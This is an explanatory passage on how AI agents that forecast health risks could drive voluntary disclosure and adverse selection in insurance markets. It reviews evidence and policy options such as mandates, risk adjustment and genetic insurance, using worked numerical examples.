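AI agents could make it much cheaper for applicants to prove to an insurer that they are healthy. Today, that may require an examination or a doctor's report. An agent with access to an applicant's medical records could gather the relevant results and send them to ten insurers in a few minutes. In the example, Dev would reveal his risk as soon as the cost of proving it fell below £50.

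The insurer would still need to know that the data were genuine. A user could edit a file, or lend a watch to a fitter friend. A hospital or laboratory could guard against edits by attaching a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes the record. Watch data would be harder to verify. Agents could also remove the inertia that keeps people silent, since an agent looking for the lowest premium would notice whenever disclosure would reduce it.

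Peppet anticipated much of this in 2011, when he imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of verified records about a person's health, finances and history that the person could share with a click. Privacy law mostly tries to give people control over their data, and he argues that control offers little protection here. Anyone who can share their records can accept a discount for doing so, and once enough people accept, those who refuse look as if they have something to hide.

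### What happened when insurers offered to watch drivers

The best evidence on this comes from car insurance. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car that tracked mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking for up to six months. Those who did received a discount for joining, about 5% on average, and later a further discount or a surcharge based on their score.

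Safer drivers were more likely to take part, as the theory predicts. In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers who had completed it made 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. They had also driven more safely during monitoring, making about 30% fewer claims than they otherwise would have.

But the market did not unravel. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme. If 15% of drivers are 22% safer than the rest, taking them out of the pool raises its average cost by only about 3%. A rise that small puts little pressure on the next-safest drivers to join the programme.

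Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked being monitored as much as losing $93. That figure includes the loss of privacy, the effort of driving more carefully and the bother of deciding. Competition also protected unmonitored drivers, because an insurer that charged them more would have lost them to rivals, few of which had monitoring programmes at the time.

Monitoring has since spread. Nine of the ten largest American car insurers now offer it, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, and a few smaller ones, such as Root, require it. Drivers who object can still choose an insurer that doesn't require it, but they would have fewer choices if more insurers did.

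Voluntary disclosure could spread faster with health data than with driving data because the records already exist, so nobody has to spend six months collecting them. But people may be more reluctant to share a psychiatric history than a record of hard braking. Life insurers also already ask for much of this information, so applicants have less left to volunteer.

There seems to be no comparable study of life policies linked to wearables. Jin and Vasserman mention John Hancock's Vitality programme as a similar scheme, but a policyholder who refuses to wear the watch only misses rewards. That differs from paying a higher price at application because the insurer suspects poor health.

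### What could keep people silent

**Some people don't know their risk.** Peppet cites Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues, who showed that unravelling can stop if some people have nothing to reveal and can't prove it. Suppose ten people are spread evenly across the five risk levels, and only one of the two at each level has a forecast. The five without forecasts have to stay silent. The two informed people with expected claims of £400 and £500 can stay silent too, because the insurer can't distinguish them from the uninformed, and the price for all seven is £343.

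Peppet doubts that this protects much privacy, since people usually know how they drive or what they eat. They are less likely to know their chance of a stroke, so ignorance should be a better defence for staying silent about health forecasts. But AI agents would weaken that defence by giving more people forecasts. If nine in ten people at each level of expected claims had a forecast, only those with forecasts of £500 would still withhold them, and insurers would charge £429 to anyone who disclosed nothing. People without a forecast would pay that price even though their expected claims average £300, so they would have a strong reason to get one.

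**People dislike disclosure, or think it unfair.** An agent that does the paperwork doesn't remove a user's dislike of being watched. Peppet also cites a study of American colleges that let applicants choose whether to report their scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test. The top scorers reported their scores, but many applicants with respectable scores did not, especially women and African Americans. The researchers suggested that these applicants may have thought the test biased. An agent that shared data by default could override such objections without its user noticing.

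**People may not assume the worst when information is withheld.** Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them and makers of fattier dressings mostly didn't. Alan Mathios, whose study Peppet describes, suggested that shoppers couldn't tell how fatty an unlabelled dressing might be. Insurers are harder to fool, because they can compare the claims of customers who disclosed with those of customers who didn't.

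**The law may limit what insurers can use.** Peppet distinguishes bans on asking for information, volunteering it and using it. A ban on asking does little, because people with favourable information will volunteer it anyway. American courts would be unlikely to accept a ban on volunteering, because it would restrict what people say about themselves. He therefore thinks bans on use, such as GINA's limits on health insurers, work best. Bans on use are hard to pass, though, since healthy people would lose their discounts. Australia's ban on genetic results leaves room for unravelling because it lets applicants volunteer good ones.

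Cryptographers have developed selective disclosure proofs, which let someone prove a single statement about a signed record without showing the rest. For example, a user could prove that her blood sugar was below a certain level without revealing the reading or anything else in the file. This would reduce over-sharing, but it would also make disclosure easier and less unpleasant. More people might then disclose, and those who couldn't produce the proof would still look risky.

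Such proofs preserve pooling only if they are coarse. Suppose insurers accept only proof that an applicant's expected claims are no more than £200. Ann and Ben would prove it and pay £150 each, while the other three would pay £400 each. But a rival could offer Ann a lower premium if she gave a more exact proof, and the unravelling would start again.

Silence is safest for people who are unable to disclose. Peppet mentions a proposal by James Miller and Lixin Gao for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they couldn't open during their lifetimes, so that nobody could infer anything from a refusal to publish. An AI company could make its health forecasts impossible to export or verify. An insurer would then have no reason to suspect a user who didn't send a forecast, though the user could still send the hospital records it was based on.

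## Which policies could keep risks pooled?

Once buyers can learn or prove their own risk, a shared price lasts only if low-risk people have to pay it, have a reason to stay, or signed up before they knew their risk. The table shows how far each policy addresses two problems. Hidden knowledge drives low-risk buyers out or limits their cover, and reclassification risk is the chance that people will have to pay more after bad news.

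| Policy | Hidden knowledge | Reclassification risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate or subsidy with one price for all | Solves it if strong enough | Solves it | Unwanted purchases, or taxes |
| Community rating alone | Makes it worse | Solves it while the pool lasts | Low-risk people leave |
| Community rating with risk adjustment | Reduces it between plans | Solves it | Insurers can manipulate the payments |
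| Group cover | Mostly solves it | Solves it for members | Cover may end with the job |
| Compulsory basic amount | Reduces it | Reduces it | Low-risk people pay more |
| Waiting periods and exclusions | Reduce it | Do nothing | Gaps in cover |
| Insurance bought before the forecast | Solves it if bought early enough | Solves it | Higher premiums at first |

No study seems to have tested any of these policies against forecasts from AI agents. The best evidence comes from health insurance, which differs in important ways from life or critical illness cover.

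### Mandates and subsidies

In the market with two types of buyer, full cover costs £8,960 at the average price, but low-risk buyers who know their risk will pay no more than £7,840. A mandate keeps them in if the penalty for going without cover exceeds the £1,120 difference. A subsidy slightly above £1,120 would also work, but taxpayers would pay it for every buyer, including those who would have bought anyway. If insurers must also charge everyone the same price, no buyer's forecast affects their premium.

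Massachusetts is a well-measured case. Starting in 1996, the state required larger insurers to accept any individual who applied, and required insurers to charge people of the same age the same price for the same plan. Healthy people could wait to buy insurance until they needed care. In 2006 the state began requiring residents to have insurance, with a penalty of up to half the price of the cheapest plan on its insurance exchange. By 2012 the penalty ranged from $228 to $1,260 a year, depending on income and age, and the poorest residents were exempt.

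Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, found that premiums and insurers' average costs fell significantly among people who bought their own cover after Massachusetts made health insurance compulsory. Average costs should fall if healthier people join a pool. They estimated that reducing adverse selection produced a welfare gain of 4.1% per person a year, or $51.1 million across the state. Their 2013 working paper put the best penalty for going uninsured at $2,190, well above the state's own, and estimated that it would bring coverage close to universal.

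The later federal mandate did much less, raising coverage only slightly and by far less than officially projected, according to *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance*, a 2026 paper. People responded more to a premium they had to pay now than to a penalty they might have to pay later. An AI agent that showed people both amounts together could make a penalty more effective, though it might also look for an exemption.

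A mandate is harder to justify for some voluntary products than for health insurance. A person with no dependants may have no use for life insurance. British income protection insurers pay out only about 40% of premiums as claims, so mandating that cover would also force people to pay for a great deal of commission and administration. The case for a mandate is stronger for long-term care and disability insurance, because almost anyone could need the cover and a simple public scheme might cost less to run.

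### Community rating and risk adjustment

Community rating on its own prevents insurers from charging sick people more, but it worsens adverse selection. If insurers may not use an applicant's medical history to set the price, buyers can exploit even an ordinary diagnosis when choosing coverage.

Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, estimated both costs. They used the claims and plan choices of a large American employer's staff to simulate a market in which everyone had to choose between a plan covering about 90% of medical costs and one covering about 60%. Under community rating, the 90% plan attracted the sickest people, and its price rose until nobody bought it. A typical person would have paid $619 a year to have the 90% plan at a price equal to its average cost for the whole population.

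The economists then let insurers charge different prices to four groups of people, sorted by health. More people bought the generous plan, but those who fell ill paid much higher premiums. A 25-year-old who did not know their future health would have paid $3,082 a year until 65 to avoid this reclassification risk, five times the cost of adverse selection. If people could save and borrow freely, the cost of reclassification risk fell to $1,540 and the cost of adverse selection to $269.

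The earlier two-type example gave the opposite ranking, with hidden knowledge costing about nine times as much as reclassification risk. Its buyers faced only one price change and were only mildly risk-averse, whereas health plans can reprice people every year for decades. The main simulations also required everyone to buy a plan, so they leave out the harm done when healthy people drop insurance. Life insurance lies between the two cases, because bad news can raise the price only until the applicant buys a long-term policy.

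Risk adjustment aims to keep the single price while removing the penalty for insuring sick people. A regulator moves money from plans with healthier members to plans with sicker ones. In the federal formula that Handel and colleagues tested, each plan receives:

payment per member = plan's average cost − market's average cost × (share of costs the plan covers ÷ average share covered)

Suppose two plans have equal numbers of members, and one covers 90% of costs while the other covers 60%, for an average coverage of 75%. The generous plan spends $7,500 per member and the basic plan $2,500, for an average of $5,000. The generous plan receives $7,500 − $5,000 × 0.90/0.75 = $1,500 per member, and the basic plan pays in the same amount. Their net costs per member become $6,000 and $4,000, which are in proportion to their coverage.

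In the simulation, risk adjustment brought 49% of people into the generous plan and was worth $349 a year to each person, more than half of the $619 loss. This result assumes the regulator can see everyone's health perfectly. Real insurers can exaggerate their members' illnesses to collect larger payments. Risk adjustment also moves money only between insurers, so it can't by itself bring back a healthy person whose agent has advised going without insurance.

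### Employers and other groups

Most people choose a job for reasons other than their health risks. If an employer gives all its workers the same cover, an AI agent's health forecast has little effect on who joins the pool. Hackmann and colleagues chose not to study employer cover in Massachusetts partly because almost everyone who was offered it already had insurance before the mandate.

Workers pay for much of their employer health insurance through lower wages. In *Mandate-Based Health Reform and the Labor Market*, Kolstad and Kowalski found that Massachusetts jobs with health insurance paid an average of $6,058 a year less than jobs without it, slightly less than the insurance cost employers. Because newly insured workers valued the insurance, the reform did less than 5% of the damage to the labour market that a wage tax funding the same insurance would have done.

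Adverse selection returns when the group offers its members a choice. The spiral at Harvard happened in an employer's scheme. *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice*, a review of health insurance in the Americas, links such spirals to employers that don't subsidise high-risk members enough. Default life and disability cover in an Australian superannuation fund could have a similar problem if agents told healthy members to opt out. A fund could prevent this by making a modest amount of cover compulsory.

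Group cover also protects people only while they belong to the group. Americans change jobs about every four years on average, according to *Continuous Renewable Coverage* (Pope, 2020), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Someone who leaves a job after a bad health forecast may have to apply for individual cover, where the forecast matters most. A right to convert group cover into an individual policy would help, but people with bad forecasts would use it most, so somebody would have to subsidise the converted policies.

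### A basic amount for everyone

Another approach pools only part of the risk. Everyone gets a basic amount of cover at one price, and anyone who wants more goes through underwriting. Suppose the government requires all buyers in the two-type market to take cover of 32, half of the possible loss, for 4.48. The table shows the guaranteed wealth each person would accept in place of their uncertain position.

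| Arrangement | Low-risk buyer | High-risk buyer | Before learning one's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No basic amount, only buyers know their risk | 92.68 | 80.80 | 90.24 |
| Basic amount, only buyers know their risk | 92.08 | 85.92 | 90.83 |
| Basic amount, insurers can see risk when selling more | 92.32 | 85.92 | 91.02 |
| Compulsory full cover at one price | 91.04 | 91.04 | 91.04 |

Half cover therefore recovers about three-quarters of the value lost to buyers' private knowledge, even if insurers still cannot tell the buyers apart. If underwriters can identify buyers' risk for cover above the basic amount, almost all of the value is recovered on average, though high-risk buyers still pay more for their extra cover.

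The same policy fails if it is voluntary. Low-risk buyers leave because they value the basic amount at 92.03 and going uninsured at 92.16. Offering the basic pool as an alternative to underwritten insurance doesn't work much better. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, a 2026 review, finds that in Australia, Chile and Germany, high-risk people gather in public schemes, where premiums don't depend on individual risk.

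Insurers could still offer a small amount of voluntary cover without asking for forecasts. This limits the damage from very large purchases, as Britain's £500,000 threshold for Huntington's results does. The limit has to apply to a person's total cover, and insurers would need to share records to enforce it, because an agent could otherwise buy the maximum from ten insurers.

### Waiting periods and exclusions

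A waiting period works well when people buy cover because they expect to claim soon. Suppose an ordinary policyholder has a 0.6% chance of claiming in each of ten years. An agent detects a warning sign and estimates its user's chance at 10% in the first year and 1% in each later year. Over the ten years, the user's expected claims are about 3.2 times those of an ordinary policyholder. If cover begins after one year, they are about 1.7 times as high over the remaining nine.

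A waiting period does almost nothing to limit adverse selection based on long-term forecasts. A user with a high polygenic index and a steady 1.8% chance of a claim each year has three times the ordinary expected claims with or without the wait. WedLock, a divorce insurance product, failed despite a four-year waiting period.

An exclusion can last longer, but it removes cover for the illness the applicant fears. It keeps low-risk people in the pool and leaves high-risk people to bear the loss themselves. An exclusion also needs a clear test of what counts as an existing condition. A diagnosis can provide one because it is dated and made by a named doctor. If insurers could exclude anything an agent had once flagged as possible, they could refuse claims from people who had neither been ill before buying cover nor seen the warning.

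### Buying insurance before the bad news

In 1994, the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that people insure against the result of a genetic test before taking it. In the two-type market, a high-risk result raises the price of full cover from 6.40 to 19.20. A policy that pays the 12.80 difference to anyone with that result costs 20% of 12.80, or 2.56. Adding the low-risk price of 6.40 gives 8.96, the same as the old pooled premium. Insurers can then charge everyone according to their risk without anyone losing money by learning it.

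*Time for Genetic Insurance* (Tabarrok, 2003) defends this as fair as well as efficient, since nobody chooses their genes. The scheme can also reward prevention. In an example from *Medical Testing and Insurance Markets* (Rees, 2004), the fair price of such insurance falls from €5,900 to €4,400 if high-risk people can spend €10,000 after the test to halve their risk.

Rees's main objection is that people already know something about their risk before they take the test. Suppose a quarter of buyers have a family history of the disease, and half of them turn out to be high-risk, compared with a tenth of everyone else. If insurers know the history, the total price is 12.80 for buyers who have one and 7.68 for the rest. If they don't, the new policy itself suffers from adverse selection. Tabarrok would make the insurance compulsory for anyone taking a test, but insurers could still charge by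 family history.

*Time-Consistent Health Insurance* (Cochrane, 1995) extended the idea to any long-term illness. Someone whose premiums rise after a diagnosis would receive a lump sum equal to the present value of the increase, and could use it to pay the higher premiums at any insurer. Cochrane's 2009 example is a healthy 25-year-old who costs $2,000 a year to cover and has a 1% chance of an illness that would raise the cost to $10,000. He would need a lump sum of $148,370 to pay the extra $8,000 a year, and with a 1% chance of needing it, insurance against the increase costs $1,483.70. The lump sum would go into an account he could spend only on premiums or medical care.

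This doesn't help people who are already ill, because nobody can insure against a loss that has already happened. Cochrane suggests that the government put money into their accounts instead.

German insurers sell something similar on a large scale. Nearly 9 million people in Germany, mainly civil servants, the self-employed and high earners, have lifelong private health insurance. Insurers may refuse applicants or exclude conditions at the start, but they can't later cancel a policy or raise a person's premium for falling ill. *German Long-Term Health Insurance* (Atal, Fang and colleagues, 2020) estimates that these contracts give people about 96% of the welfare they would get from the best possible long-term contract.

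Customers stay in these contracts because they pay more than their expected claims while they are young. In the earlier pool of 1,000 policyholders, healthy members had expected claims of £250 a year but the average was £380, so they could save money by leaving. If everyone had prepaid £130 for each later year, the insurer could charge them all £250. An agent searching for a better price would then find no reason for a healthy user to switch.

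Young people often can't afford to prepay that much, so competitive long-term contracts insure only part of the reclassification risk, according to *The Welfare Effects of Long-Term Health Insurance*. These contracts also tie customers to one company. Atal's study of Chile, as summarised by the American economic research organisation NBER, found that people would pay about 13% more in premiums to avoid being tied in this way.

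### Why continuous forecasts leave less time

People can insure against bad news about their health only if they buy cover before they receive it. Someone with a genetic test booked for Tuesday, for example, can buy cover on Monday. If an AI agent reads its user's records and watch data every day, the only such opportunity comes before the user first connects the data. After that, the user already has the agent's latest forecast whenever they decide whether to buy.

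Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 people like Cochrane's 25-year-old into 100 with a 5.5% chance of the illness and 900 with a 0.5% chance. The fair price of insurance against a higher premium is now about $8,160 for the first group and $742 for the second. A man in the first group has no diagnosis and feels well, but the fair price for him is almost $6,700 higher than before the forecast. If the insurer can't see the forecast, he buys at the old price while people in the second group stay out of the market.

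In theory, a contract could pay out every time a forecast raised the user's premium. The insurer would have to see each forecast as soon as the user did, and both would have to trust the model that made it. The user would also have to hold the contract before the first forecast, which an agent given ten years of medical records might make within minutes.

This favours buying very early. Cochrane suggests that parents could insure their children, even before birth. Tabarrok's compulsory version seems much less practical for agents than for genetic tests. A laboratory could ask to see a customer's policy before analysing their DNA, but a chatbot would have to ask before discussing a cholesterol reading.

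Some people would want genetic insurance even if their medical care were free. Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Insurance* (2024) describes work by Schernberg showing that a payout can help people with bad news plan their lives and spend more while they are well. For instance, a woman with a BRCA mutation, who has a 55% to 72% lifetime risk of breast cancer, might prefer to travel now rather than save for an old age she is less likely to reach.

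### When prediction pays for prevention

In *The Crystal Ball Paradox*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, the economist Justin Sydnor argues that insurers should use new technology to prevent losses, because using it to pick out the safest customers erodes the protection they sell. Competition between insurers can make this approach difficult.

*Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) models insurers that can reduce their customers' risk as well as measure it. The best prevention package may attract the people most likely to need it. Plans may then face what Chan calls a trilemma, in which they have to weaken the package, stop offering separate policies for different risks, or subsidise high-risk customers.

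Suppose high-risk customers cost an insurer £2,000 a year and low-risk ones £500. A prevention programme costs £100 per high-risk customer and cuts their claims by £400, a net saving of £300 each. Two equally large plans charge everyone the same price, but only one offers the programme. That plan attracts more high-risk customers, who still cost more to cover than low-risk ones.

| Plan | Share at high risk | Average cost |
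|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 60% | £1,220 |
| Without the programme | 40% | £1,100 |

The plan with the programme saves £300 on every high-risk customer, but it has to charge more because it attracts more of them. If both plans offered the programme and had the same mix of customers, each would cost £1,100. The insurer could make the programme less attractive, put everyone in one plan, or find money to support its high-risk members. It could keep the programme if each high-risk member brought a payment to whichever plan they joined.

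Selection discourages insurers from offering prevention only when high-risk people value it more than others do. A reward for running might appeal mostly to healthy customers, so competition would not discourage it in the same way. Broader cover can also encourage prevention, because an insurer that pays 90% of medical costs keeps more of the savings than one that pays 60%. If people can't buy the preventive services that their plans leave out, selection increases avoidable illness as well as changing premiums. An AI agent could reduce that effect by arranging screening for its user, but only if the screening were available elsewhere.

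Risk adjustment could supply the subsidy, but badly timed payments can undo the benefit. Suppose a plan receives $3,000 a year for each member with diabetes and spends $500 to prevent one case. It saves $3,000 in claims but loses the $3,000 payment, so it is $500 worse off. *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals* (Chan, 2026) finds that recalculating payments every year can discourage prevention in this way, and that predicting next year's spending more accurately can even reduce welfare. Agent data would therefore not necessarily improve risk adjustment. Both results are theoretical, and the size of these effects in practice is unknown.

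### Should insurers see the agent's data?

Governments could require applicants to hand over their agents' health forecasts, let insurers use them only with consent, or ban their use. Prospect's *Genetics and Insurance* notes that economic efficiency, fairness and privacy often conflict in such rules.

Requiring applicants to disclose their agents' conclusions does the most to remove hidden knowledge. It fits American life insurers' argument that they need to know what the applicant knows. But it does nothing about reclassification risk. The Health Care Blog's *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2012) notes that when people must disclose genetic test results, they can no longer insure against having bad genes. High-risk applicants would be worse off, as would people who avoid a useful agent because an insurer might ask for its conclusions. Insurers would also receive some unreliable forecasts.

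Requiring consent may still lead to the same prices as full disclosure, because of disclosure unravelling. Rees sees an advantage in this if insurers can't tell who has been tested. People then lose nothing by learning their risk, so they take the test, and everyone who buys gets full cover. Compared with a ban that leaves low-risk buyers with partial cover, this raises the average position in the two-type market from 90.24 to 90.96. High-risk buyers gain nothing, and healthy people who keep their data private pay as if they were ill.

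If insurers are banned from using genetic information, healthy people subsidise the rest for as long as they stay insured. Patient groups have good reasons to want a ban, since fear of insurers can put people off tests and research. Tabarrok, writing about the findings of Azevedo and colleagues, warns that a ban could make insurance collapse. Both concerns can be right at different times, depending on how many applicants have useful forecasts of their own health.

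The best rule therefore depends on whether people can leave the pool and how much cover they can buy. The suggestions below about which rule suits which market are judgements based on evidence from related markets.

| Product | Rule that seems to fit | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Community-rated health insurance | Ban | Healthy people, who pay more than their own expected costs |
| Default life and disability cover through work | Ban | Healthy members, usually by a small amount |
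| Modest individual life policies | Ban on using forecasts, while insurers still ask about diagnoses | Other policyholders, if many users buy after bad news |
| Very large life policies | Requirement | High-risk applicants |
| Individual critical illness and disability cover | Consent, once accurate forecasts are common | People with bad forecasts or a strong wish for privacy |
| Long-term care insurance | Ban, with compulsory basic cover | Low-risk people, who can't opt out |

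Critical illness insurance is the hardest case because it is voluntary, it pays out on the events that agents try to forecast, and the estimated effects of genetic prediction are largest there. Consent would probably keep the market open for most people by no longer pooling the risks that agents can predict. Patient groups could fairly object that this abandons the people who most need cover.

Rees would tax low-risk policies and subsidise high-risk ones. In the two-type market, a tax of 2.56 on each low-risk policy would pay for a subsidy of 10.24 on each high-risk one, and everyone would pay 8.96 again. But low-risk buyers will pay at most 7.84, so if they are free to leave, the tax can't exceed 1.44. A tax of 1.44 would cut the high-risk price from 19.20 to 13.44. To lower it further, the government would have to use general taxation or make the insurance compulsory.
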